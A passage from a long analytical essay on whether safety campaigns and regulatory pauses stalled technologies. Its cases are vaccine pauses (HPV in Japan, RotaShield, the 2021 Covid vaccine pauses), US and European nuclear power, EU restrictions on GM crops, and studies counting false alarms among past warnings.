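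A rough check supports that estimate. About 3 million more girls would have been vaccinated. A Japanese woman has about a 0.3% chance of dying of cervical cancer, so if the vaccine prevents 60% of those deaths, it would have saved about 5,400 lives. Better screening or treatment could lower that total, but counting women born after 2007 who missed the vaccine would raise it.

Simms and colleagues also calculated that restoring coverage in 2020, and offering the vaccine to those who had missed it, would prevent about 60% of the deaths. Japan resumed its recommendation in April 2022 and offered free catch-up doses, but many of the women did not take up the offer, and some had already been infected. The final toll should therefore be between about 2,000 and 5,700 deaths.

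Ireland had a similar scare, but its health service kept recommending the HPV vaccine. Parents blamed the vaccine for chronic fatigue, and uptake among schoolgirls fell from 87% to 51% in two years. The health service ran a campaign with Laura Brennan, a young woman dying of cervical cancer, and by 2018–19 uptake had recovered to about 70%. Part of the difference from Japan is that Irish nurses give the vaccine in schools, which makes it easier to accept. But that alone can't explain the gap between Ireland's low of 51% and Japan's of less than 1%. The Japanese ministry's withdrawal of its recommendation probably did more damage than the television reports.

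### RotaShield

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. RotaShield, the first American vaccine against it, went on sale in August 1998. In the trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another and blocks it. That difference could easily have been due to chance.

By July 1999 doctors had reported 15 cases of intussusception, in which part of the bowel folds into itself, after vaccination with the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. The CDC asked them to postpone further doses until November while it investigated. The investigators found that infants were more than twenty times as likely as usual to develop the condition in the two weeks after the first dose, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The best later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000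 infants.

This warning was true, and the pause served its purpose, but it is less clear that withdrawing the vaccine was right. Vaccinating all 4 million American babies born each year would have caused about 400 bowel obstructions, most of them treatable. Rotavirus was putting about 55,000 American children in hospital each year and killing 20 to 60, so a vaccine that prevented half of these hospital stays and deaths would probably have done more good than harm even in the United States.

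In poor countries, RotaShield's expected benefits far outweighed its risks. About one child in 300 in the developing world died of rotavirus before the age of five. A vaccine that halved those deaths would have saved about 170 lives for every 100,000 infants vaccinated. Even if all ten bowel obstructions it caused in that group had been fatal, it would have saved 17 times as many children as it killed. But officials in poorer countries could hardly offer their citizens a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and RotaShield was never used there.

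Two replacements reached the American and European markets in 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each, large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. Nobody can say how many lives were lost in between, because it is unclear how many children in poor countries would have received RotaShield. It was expensive, and new vaccines then often took a decade or more to reach those countries. If it had reached one child in ten there, it would have prevented roughly 22,000 deaths a year.

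### The Covid vaccine pauses of 2021

In March 2021 several vaccinated Europeans developed unusual blood clots along with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine on 11 March, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain followed within days. The European Medicines Agency announced on 18 March that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed, though many soon restricted the vaccine to older people. The vaccine did cause the clots, in roughly one recipient in 50,000 to 100,000. They were more common in younger people, who were also least at risk from Covid.

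American regulators recommended a pause in the similar Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April, after six cases among 6.8 million doses. They lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning.

Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the European interruption for France and Italy while it was under way. They concluded that delaying vaccinations would cause many more deaths than the clots, even under pessimistic assumptions about the side effect. They did not model the regulators' main reason for stopping, which was the risk to public trust if vaccinations had continued and the clots had then made headlines.

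Surveys suggest that people lost confidence mainly in the paused vaccine. YouGov found in late March 2021 that most people in Germany, France and Spain now thought the AstraZeneca vaccine unsafe, while opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines had hardly changed. Kim Sønderskov and colleagues found that Danes were as willing to be vaccinated against Covid after the suspension as before. Denmark dropped AstraZeneca in April but had still given two doses of other vaccines to more than three-quarters of its population by the end of the year.

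The American evidence is more mixed. In an April 2021 poll by the health research group KFF, 46% of adults were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with 69% for Pfizer's and Moderna's. About one in ten unvaccinated adults said the news about the Johnson & Johnson vaccine had made them less likely to want any Covid vaccine. Some of them probably did not want one anyway and gave the news as a more acceptable reason.

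Vaccinations in the United States also peaked at about 3.4 million a day in the week of the Johnson & Johnson pause and then declined. Critics blamed the pause, but Johnson & Johnson had supplied under 4% of doses, and by mid-April most people eager to be vaccinated had already been. The timing alone does not establish whether the decline came from the pause or from falling demand.

The effects were worse in countries with fewer vaccines to choose from. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which had no other vaccine, postponed its first vaccinations after the European suspensions and later gave back 1.3 million of its 1.7 million AstraZeneca doses because it could not use them before they expired. European countries could offer their citizens Pfizer within weeks.

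### Pauses with an end and pauses without one

Official pauses have differed most in how they were supposed to end.

| Pause | Condition for resuming | What happened | Other vaccine for the disease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough, Sweden, 1979 | A safer, more effective vaccine | Resumed after 17 years | No |
| HPV, Japan, 2013 | Ministry able to inform the public properly | Recommendation returned after almost nine years | No |
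| RotaShield, United States, 1999 | Results of an investigation, expected by November | Manufacturer withdrew it after three months | No |
| AstraZeneca, Germany and France, 2021 | European regulator's ruling, due in days | Resumed after four days | Yes |
| Johnson & Johnson, United States, 2021 | Review by expert advisers | Resumed after ten days | Yes |

Swedish doctors had a condition for resuming vaccination, but it depended on an invention and had no date. The Japanese ministry was waiting until it judged the public well enough informed, and every year of delay gave parents another reason to think that something was wrong. The 1999 and 2021 pauses each covered one named product and one named side effect, and officials said who would review the evidence and roughly when. American officials did much the same in 1955, when they halted polio vaccination for a few weeks after a contaminated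 batch paralysed children.

A short, well-explained pause may still do harm. As the last column of the table shows, the two pauses that did least damage to vaccination were also the two in which people could take a different vaccine. Both also happened during a pandemic, when most adults badly wanted to be vaccinated. RotaShield is the best test without those advantages, and it is encouraging, though it is only one case. After its withdrawal, American coverage with other infant vaccines barely changed, and most parents later accepted its replacements.

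A short pause can also do lasting damage to a product's reputation. Many Europeans refused AstraZeneca long after regulators had cleared it for their age group. A 2021 experiment by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues suggests that officials would gain little by playing down the risk. The researchers showed Danes and Americans descriptions of a Covid vaccine. Open statements about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and did not increase willingness.

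## Historical comparisons: how far campaigns caused the stalls

A campaign can cause a stall, hasten one that was already coming, or happen at the same time. To tell these apart, it helps to check whether the stall began after the campaign had grown strong, and whether the technology fared worse in countries with strong campaigns than in countries with weak ones.

### When American utilities stopped ordering reactors

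Montgomery and Quirk (1978) compiled reactor orders in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* 14 months before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, and those orders suggest that the American stall began before the accident. Many people still date the stall to the accident itself. Poberejsky, in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, blames it for halting the growth of the country's reactor fleet and counts 2.3 million premature deaths that nuclear power could have prevented.

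| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Net orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 5 | 33 |
| 1973 | 37 | 5 | 32 |
| 1974 | 33 | 11 | 22 |
| 1975 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 10 | −7 |

Utilities cancelled eight more reactors in 1977 and eventually cancelled every one they had ordered after 1973, according to Congressional Digest's *U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all American cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The mass protests also came after orders had collapsed. The best known, at Seabrook in New Hampshire, led to about 1,400 arrests in May 1977.

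The accident still mattered, since 60% of the cancellations followed it. It probably led utilities to abandon many half-built plants and made a recovery less likely. By 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 reactors, nearly 45% of all the capacity they had ordered, according to Power Magazine's *The Big Picture*.

### Demand, interest and cheap early reactors

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and by 2% or 3% a year for the rest of the decade. A utility that ordered a reactor in 1973 for use in 1983 expected to need about twice as much power by then. At 2.5% growth it needed only 28% more, which its plants already under construction could often supply.

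Interest rates rose at the same time, which hurts nuclear power more than coal or gas because most of a reactor's cost comes before it sells any electricity. If a utility borrows at 10% a year and spreads the building cost evenly over construction, interest adds about 35% to the cost of a six-year project and about 87% to that of a twelve-year one. Objectors, inspectors and careless contractors could therefore all make a plant much more expensive by delaying it.

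GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, begins its account of the nuclear industry's troubles with the 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed, then turns to new safety rules, and then to Three Mile Island. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, listed much the same causes in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), along with operating problems and growing public opposition. It also blamed the industry for committing to large reactors before completing any. But some utilities had built reactors on budget under the same rules, so good management could overcome many of these problems.

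The low prices of the 1960s were also misleading. Between 1962 and 1966, General Electric, Westinghouse and smaller manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices, and Montgomery and Quirk report that the plants cost the manufacturers far more to build than the utilities paid. Some of the apparent rise in costs afterwards therefore came from the end of these discounts. This weakens Lang's estimate of the lives lost to unbuilt reactors, which assumed that the falling costs of those early years could have continued.

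### How much objectors and safety rules added

The best evidence against the campaigners also comes from Montgomery and Quirk. The reported cost of a new reactor rose from about $150 per kilowatt of capacity in the late 1960s to $560 in 1976, while general prices rose by about two-thirds. They blame shortages of parts, labour and licensing staff for most of the rise before 1970. For the rise after that, they mainly blame "intervenors", objectors who formally joined licensing hearings and pressed for environmental and antitrust reviews and stricter safety standards. In 1971, objectors to the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland won a court ruling that forced regulators to examine each plant's environmental effects properly.

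Montgomery and Quirk reached this conclusion from a narrative history and judged the data too poor for a statistical test. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) adds some statistical support. Nuclear plants cost more to build in states with stronger environmental politics, but coal plants did not. High wages would have raised the cost of both, so local opposition is a plausible explanation, although nuclear plants may differ from coal plants in other ways. Some leading environmentalists of the time openly preferred coal as a "bridge fuel", and the use of coal in place of nuclear power turned out to be the main substitution harm.

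Part of the delay may have made reactors safer. Reactors that took longer to get an operating licence went on to have fewer minor safety incidents than similar reactors of the same age. That may be because slow licensing exposed faults, or because the companies that went slowly were more careful.

Using detailed building accounts, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that American construction costs more than doubled each time the country's nuclear capacity doubled. In three of the four most common designs, the first plant was the cheapest. From 1976 to 1987, indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings accounted for 72% of the increase for one standard design. The people who kept the federal cost records blamed new safety rules, constant redesign, rework and low morale, but didn't say how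 much each contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues then tried to separate the causes of rising costs for one part of the plant, the steel and concrete containment building that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of the increase to inspectors and safety staff interfering with the work, and about 30% to research and redesign, including a much thicker steel shell. The remaining 40% came from falling productivity less directly linked to safety, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

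These shares are rough, and safety rules probably affected the other two as well. The containment building accounted for only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s, so the 30% may not hold for the whole plant. The 30% also measures the effect of safety work regardless of who demanded it. Regulators would have tightened some rules after the Browns Ferry fire and Three Mile Island even without protests.

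### As low as reasonably achievable

Supporters of nuclear power complain most about a rule called ALARA, short for "as low as reasonably achievable". American plants must keep the public's radiation dose below a fixed limit, about a third of what people receive from natural sources, and ALARA requires operators to reduce it further wherever they reasonably can. The rule is based on the assumption that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportional risk of cancer. Scientists cannot confirm this at low doses, because any extra cancers are too few to detect.

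Critics argue that ALARA never defines how much protection is enough. If reactors get cheaper, operators can afford more protection, so regulators can call it reasonable, and nuclear power never becomes much cheaper than its rivals.

In principle ALARA has a stopping point, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, weighs costs against benefits by putting a price on radiation. Its guidance values avoiding one person-rem at about 5,200 dollars. A person-rem is one person receiving roughly three years' worth of natural radiation. The NRC assumes that this carries a 0.058% risk of serious harm, mainly fatal cancer, so the price is about 9 million dollars per case avoided, close to the 7.9 million dollars per death that Jarvis and colleagues used for German air pollution. In practice a company that fears delay may do more than the guidance requires. But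 many of the expensive rules of the 1970s concerned fires, earthquakes and paperwork, and abolishing ALARA would leave most of them in place.

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, to reconsider ALARA and the assumption behind it, and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. The following month he dismissed one of the NRC's five commissioners. In January 2026 the Energy Department moved to drop ALARA from its own directives, which cover its laboratories but not commercial power stations.

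It is too early to tell whether this will make reactors cheaper, but the dismissal has already raised doubts about the NRC's independence. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering warns that the public may turn against nuclear power if people associate it with an overbearing government. The Philippines finished a reactor at Bataan under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos, but corruption and secrecy had discredited the plant as much as any safety campaign had, and the new government mothballed it soon after Marcos fell in 1986.

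### Did costs rise everywhere?

If campaigners were the main cause of rising costs, costs should have risen most where campaigners had the most power. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all ever built. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary by the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where two of them worked, describes the United States as an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries and fell in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs the reactors. The researchers concluded that nuclear power has no built-in tendency to get more expensive.

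Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, whose earlier work the study had criticised, objected in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"* that its figures leave out interest, and with it much of the cost of slow construction. They also argued that the official French accounts omit 10 billion euros of engineering and start-up costs. Including those costs and full interest raises the cost of the French programme from the study's 73 billion euros to 106 billion. South Korea was the only one of the seven countries where recent costs had clearly fallen, and its figures came from its own utility and were not independently audited.

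Koomey and colleagues are right that leaving out interest hides the cost of delay, including delay that objectors cause. They also complained that the data were secret, but the Breakthrough Institute now offers them for download. A later comparison, AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, finds that South Korean costs fell from about $3,500 per kilowatt for the first reactor to $1,700 in the late 1990s, then rose slightly. It uses the same data, so it does not resolve the doubts about them.

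Both sides agree that national conditions matter a great deal. Nuclear costs rose in most countries, including some where protesters had little influence, so campaigners cannot be the whole explanation. But they probably contributed, because costs rose most in the United States, where hearings and courts gave objectors many ways to intervene.

In 1986 the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared the anti-nuclear movements of France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He argued that their influence depended less on their size than on how open each country's political system was to them. France had large protests, including one in 1977 at which a demonstrator died, but its centralised state and single state-owned utility kept building reactors. The country now gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power.

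### After Chernobyl

Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) blame a different opponent, fossil fuel interests, in their preliminary paper *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They compare the growth of reactor fleets in 34 countries before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. Countries added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year afterwards, and democracies 0.7 to 1.2 fewer. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, reports that the slowdown in democracies was sharper where there were large fossil fuel reserves.

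Coal, oil and gas interests may have exploited public fear of nuclear power. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies rose after Chernobyl, and members of Congress became more likely to vote against nuclear power when they received more of this money. Newspapers that carried more fossil fuel advertising printed more anti-nuclear articles. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions spoke against nuclear power more often than before, though they were no more likely than others to raise other safety issues.

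This is good evidence that commercial rivals used the accident, but it does not show that the accident caused the slowdown. Reactors take years to build, so the number that open in any year reflects decisions made long before. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that, as of 1984, every American reactor operating or under construction had been ordered in or before 1974, and no utility would seriously consider a new one. Growth in American nuclear power would have stopped around 1990 even without the Chernobyl accident. Oil prices also halved in early 1986, which made the alternatives to nuclear power cheaper. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) treats the accident as one factor among several.

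Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl caused the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. If each person killed by air pollution loses about ten years of life, that is around 32 million deaths, more than three times Lang's highest figure. They caution against taking the number literally, and it is almost certainly much too high.

### Austria and Germany

Austria is the clearest case of opponents stopping a reactor. In November 1978, four months before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and it never ran. Campaigners had forced the vote, but party politics also helped them. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he would resign if he lost, so some conservatives voted against the plant to get rid of him. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so either the campaign or the opposition to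 Kreisky could have decided the result.

In Germany the campaign took much longer. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, and the movement helped to create the Green party, which entered the federal government in 1998 and negotiated the first phase-out. Merkel's government later extended the reactors' lives. It reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima accident, two weeks before an election in Baden-Württemberg that the Greens were threatening to win. The largest demonstrations came after the reversal, so they did not cause it. The earlier decades of campaigning probably contributed more to it, because they had given Merkel a rival party that would benefit if she hesitated.

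Other countries saw the same accident and responded differently. Britain and France kept their reactors running, which suggests that Fukushima alone was not enough.

### GM crops in Europe

The European halt on GM crops followed the campaign closely. In the mid-1990s many Europeans had no strong views on GM food. British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and for a time it outsold the ordinary kind, partly because it was cheaper. Then a series of events alarmed the public:

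- In March 1996 the British government admitted that BSE, or mad cow disease, had probably killed people, after years of assurances that beef was safe.
- Later that year the first American GM soybeans arrived, mixed with ordinary ones.
- In February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

BSE and Dolly made people distrust food regulators and biologists, though neither involved GM crops. Campaigners had been organising since the 1980s and were ready to use that distrust. Activists tore up trial plots, blocked ships and dressed as superheroes to occupy the offices of Monsanto, the American company that led the GM seed business. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In 1998 Monsanto spent five million dollars on a European advertising campaign, which failed to win people over.

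Friends of the Earth and others also put pressure on supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and the other large chains had followed by the spring of 1999. This cost the shops little, because GM ingredients had saved them only a small amount and shoppers saw no benefit. Europeans continued to accept insulin made by GM bacteria, which had an obvious benefit to patients.

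The EU's voting rules also let a minority of governments block approvals of GM crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and 26 were enough to block a decision. Campaigners could therefore stop approvals in all fifteen member states by persuading only five governments. Green parties were also in government in France and Germany.

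American officials suspected that the halt was really meant to protect European farmers. It did shut out most American maize, since a shipment might contain unapproved varieties. But it also hurt European seed companies that were developing GM crops and farmers who wanted to grow them. The economists Gregory Graff and David Zilberman suggested that Europe's chemical companies had less reason to fight the restrictions because they had fallen behind American ones in crop biotechnology and still earned a lot from pesticides. That may explain why the industry resisted weakly, but it does not explain why shoppers changed their minds.

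### Why Europe still imports GM feed

Europe never stopped buying GM soybeans, because the halt affected only new approvals and the EU had already approved the main GM soybean in 1996. It imports around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, most of it GM and grown in the Americas, to feed pigs, poultry and cattle.

Banning the feed would have been expensive, because European farmers cannot grow enough protein to replace it. The need had grown in 2001, when the EU responded to BSE by banning meat and bone meal from all farm animals' feed and farmers replaced it largely with soy. Shoppers also rarely notice GM feed, because the EU requires labels on GM food but not on meat, milk or eggs from animals that ate GM feed.

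The campaign against GM crops stopped products that were visible and easy to replace, but not those that were hidden and cheap. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that GM crops are dangerous to grow, since the EU moved the growing to Brazil and Argentina.

### Gene editing and a category from 1990

The EU's first law on releasing GM organisms, passed in 1990, defined them as organisms whose genes people had altered in a way that does not occur naturally. It exempted older techniques, including using radiation to cause random mutations. CRISPR, the tool that made precise gene editing cheap, arrived in 2012. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants counted as GM organisms, so a plant with one small deliberate change faced the full GM rules that plants with thousands of random mutations were exempt from.

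In 2023 the European Commission proposed simpler rules for some gene-edited plants. The EU adopted them in June 2026, but they take effect about two years later. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or make a known insecticide do not qualify, and GM plants with genes from other species stay under the old rules. Nearly all GM crops tolerate weedkillers, make an insecticide or do both, so the EU has kept its strictest rules for the products that people campaigned against in the 1990s.

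Because the category was based on a method, it covered a technology that nobody had in mind when they wrote it, and amending it took 14 years from the invention of CRISPR. A category of unpopular products is hard to narrow because any government that tries has to reopen the whole argument. Defining the category by the plant's traits, as the National Academies recommended for GM crops, would have avoided much of this.

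### Putting a number on protest

Charlie Harrison, a researcher who has taken part in protests against AI, has tried to estimate the influence of protest movements in percentage points, as the difference between the chance of an event with protests and without them. If the European halt had an 80% chance with protests and a 40% chance without them, for example, their influence would be 40 points. Harrison estimates 30 to 50 points for the halt and 10 to 30 for Germany's phase-out.

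These are one author's judgements. The GM case rests on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians, and the others on a few hours each. Harrison first measured the influence of protest by treating each event as certain, because it had happened, and subtracting the chance that it would have happened without protest. Harrison changed this definition after a reader pointed out that it overstates the influence of protest, since an event that happened may not have been certain. The cases include only technologies that were protested against and held back, so they cannot show how often protest fails.

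Still, the ranking is sensible. The European halt on GM crops came soon after the campaign, without any accident involving GM food, while Germany gave up nuclear power only after the Fukushima disaster in Japan.

### Longer histories of resistance

Martin Bauer, a social psychologist, compared nuclear power, computers and biotechnology in *Resistance to New Technology* (1995). He likened resistance to pain, which is unpleasant but signals where something is wrong in the body. By this account, opponents can improve a technology by alerting its developers to a fault, as they did with the old whooping cough vaccine. But pain can also persist after an injury has healed, just as Europe's GM rules outlasted most of the evidence for them.

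Calestous Juma was a Kenyan scholar of innovation who supported GM crops. His *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), which covers cases from coffee to refrigeration, argues that people mostly resist the losses they expect from a new technology, not its novelty, and that established industries often organise the resistance. In 1886 American dairy farmers persuaded Congress to tax margarine, partly by calling it unhealthy, and the tax lasted until 1950. Some states also made sellers dye it pink. Margarine survived because people wanted it and manufacturers could make it cheaply. A reactor is easier to stop, since one refused licence can end a project worth billions.

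Campaigners' choice of allies also matters. *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI, argues that American environmentalism lost influence when it became tied to the Democratic Party. Legislation became harder to pass, and policy swung back and forth with each president. Early campaigns against local projects, such as a reactor planned for Bodega Bay in California, often drew support from both parties. The lesson comes from one movement in one country, and AI Impacts warns against relying on it too heavily.

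### Caused, hastened or accompanied

| Stall | Main other causes | Likely part of campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| American reactor orders, from 1975 | Slower demand, high interest rates, poor management | Accompanied the collapse in orders, then hastened cancellations by adding cost and delay |
| Austria's finished reactor, 1978 | Anger at the chancellor | Caused it |
| Fewer new reactors in democracies after 1986 | Orders had already dried up; fossil fuels became cheaper | Mostly accompanied it |
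| Germany's early closures, 2011 | Fukushima, a close state election | Hastened them |
| European halt on GM approvals, 1999 | BSE, voting rules, no benefit to shoppers | Caused it, with help from BSE |

The American entry is the least certain, because Montgomery and Quirk's account would give objectors a larger role. If objectors had not raised costs after 1970, more utilities might have kept their orders through the recession, though lower costs would not have created demand for the electricity.

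A campaign that played a small part in a large stall can do more harm than one that caused a small stall. If the German closures killed about 1,000 people a year, protesters would be responsible for 100 to 300 of those deaths, based on Harrison's 10 to 30 percentage points. The reactors that were never built worldwide might have prevented 500,000 to 4 million deaths. If campaigners caused only a tenth of that loss, they would be responsible for 50,000 to 400,000 deaths.

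## Reviews of past warnings: which proved right and which proved false

Critics of safety campaigns chose nuclear power, GM crops and vaccines as examples of excessive worry, and left out asbestos, where the warnings proved right. To find out how often warnings are wrong, researchers have to collect many of them and judge each one by the same rules.

### Dangers that governments missed

In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles looked like jagged glass under a microscope. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later. By then asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected at least 250,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years.

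In 2001 the European Environment Agency, an EU body that supplies governments with environmental information, published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 histories. In most of them, years or decades passed between the first credible warning and effective action, and officials often had enough information to act much sooner.

All 14 cases are missed dangers, because the agency picked hazards whose harm was already well established. The collection therefore shows how governments come to ignore warnings, but not how often warnings are right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution. The representatives pointed to a list of about 25 scares in the American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* (1997), but after a closer look they declined to put forward even the strongest half-dozen.

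The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) added more missed dangers, including leaded petrol and second-hand smoke, and a chapter on false alarms.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

That chapter, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, extends a 2007 journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. The researchers searched for phrases such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. The American Council on Science and Health's list is a source for 28 of them.

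The researchers counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. They defined high confidence as 67% or more, a threshold borrowed from the UN's climate panel. For each case they looked first at reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national reviews, then journal articles.

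Only four cases passed, a total that both publications give. Counting the entries in the chapter's full list gives these totals for each category:

| Category | Cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Ozone loss, asbestos in schools, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | GM organisms, mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine, coffee and pancreatic cancer |
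| "Too narrow a definition of risk" | 7 | Nuclear power, hair dyes and cancer |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin, food irradiation, swine flu, maize blight |

Two of the four false alarms did not lead to restrictions on a technology. In 1976 the American government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a rare nerve disease in about one recipient in 100,000 to 200,000. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a leaf disease returned as badly as the year before. Only the other two, over saccharin and food irradiation, are the kind of mistake that critics of safety campaigns usually have in mind.

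Hansen and colleagues conclude that worry about false alarms is not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle. Their count cannot support that conclusion, though it does show that many supposed false alarms were real dangers. By this test, 28 of the 88 were real risks, even though the people who drew up the lists had a strong incentive to choose the clearest false alarms.

### What the count leaves out

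Nuclear power, GM crops and vaccines are all on the list, and none counts as a false alarm. The MMR scare is classed as an alarm "without regulation" because no health agency told parents to stop vaccinating, but parents stopped anyway and measles came back. Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, is in the same category. Its maker withdrew it in 1983 because of lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects, although large studies found no link. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. A definition that covers only official rules leaves out the harm that frightened parents, lawyers and shops can cause.

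In a rough recount, leaving out the 32 undecided cases gives four false alarms in 56, or 7%. Also counting the warnings about MMR, Bendectin, coffee and spermicides, which were all false but led to no regulation, raises this to at least eight in 56, or 14%.

Hansen and Tickner classify nuclear power under "too narrow a definition of risk" because its defenders talk about accidents and radiation but overlook waste and cost. Cost is a good reason not to buy a reactor, but it is not evidence that a safety warning was right.

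In *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that the researchers had classed risks as "real" by treating cautious official assumptions as facts and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. One example was the assumption that children would swallow soil contaminated with dioxin, an industrial poison. The list includes Times Beach, a Missouri town that the government bought out and emptied in 1983 because of dioxin. In 1991 a federal health official who had recommended the evacuation said it had probably been unnecessary. Dioxin is dangerous at high enough doses, so the risk could have been real but too small to justify moving the town.

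The standards for the two verdicts are also unequal, since proving that something is harmless is much harder than finding some sign of harm. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. Some of the undecided cases have since become clearer, in both directions:

- A review for the World Health Organization found no association between mobile phones and head cancers, according to ARPANSA (2024), Australia's radiation safety agency. Nearly everyone now uses a phone, so even a small extra risk should also be visible in cancer registries, as *Trends in the incidence of brain cancer* points out.
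- IARC (2023), the cancer agency, classified PFOA as carcinogenic to humans. Manufacturers long used this chemical to make Teflon, and "Teflon causes health problems" was another of the undecided cases, although a finished pan contains very little PFOA.

People on both sides of this debate have strong sympathies. The European Environment Agency admitted that its authors were "not without strong views", as most had taken part in the events they described. Tickner had co-edited a book on putting the precautionary principle into practice. On the other side, the American Council on Science and Health has taken money from food and chemical companies. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of environmental regulation, called the 2013 volume political in an article on Cambridge Network, but it wrongly listed MMR among the undecided cases. It helps that Hansen and Tickner published their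 full list, so anyone can reclassify the cases.

The most serious omission is the harm caused by caution. *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 volume, concedes that a general analysis of costs and benefits was beyond its scope. The 88-case study never counts a restriction as a false alarm if the danger was real, however small the danger and however much good the restriction prevented. Withdrawing RotaShield would therefore count as justified caution, even though the vaccine could have saved many children in poor countries.

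The European Environment Agency's *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction* repeats the agency's view that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and clearly allocated, while those of inaction are harder to see. That is true of the costs of prevention to a company that loses a product, but it was not true of the costs to the Indian children who might have eaten Golden Rice or the Germans who breathed smoke from coal plants.

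### A count that starts from the warnings

The sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 public controversies over technology from 1948 to 1971. He took them from a collection an earlier researcher had made in the 1970s, rather than from lists of alleged hoaxes. He judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources.

Mazur's false alarm rate of 42% is far higher than the rate Hansen and colleagues found, mainly because Mazur counted warnings whether or not a regulator acted on them. It is still not a reason to ignore warnings, because by the threshold formula, a warning with a 58% chance of being true justifies precaution whenever the harm avoided is at least about three-quarters of the benefit given up.

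Mazur also looked for early signs that a warning was true. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution rather than from officials or campaigners, and when they appeared alone rather than amid other scares. The amount of news coverage made no difference.

Judging warnings by the standing of their source would have failed for vaccines. Doctors at respected London hospitals started both the whooping cough scare and the MMR scare, and a leading journal published the MMR paper. Rachel Carson, who warned about pesticides in *Silent Spring* (1962), was a writer working outside any laboratory, but she was right about the damage to wildlife.

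### Thalidomide

The German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sedative, and doctors later recommended it for morning sickness. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell it in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object before sales could begin.

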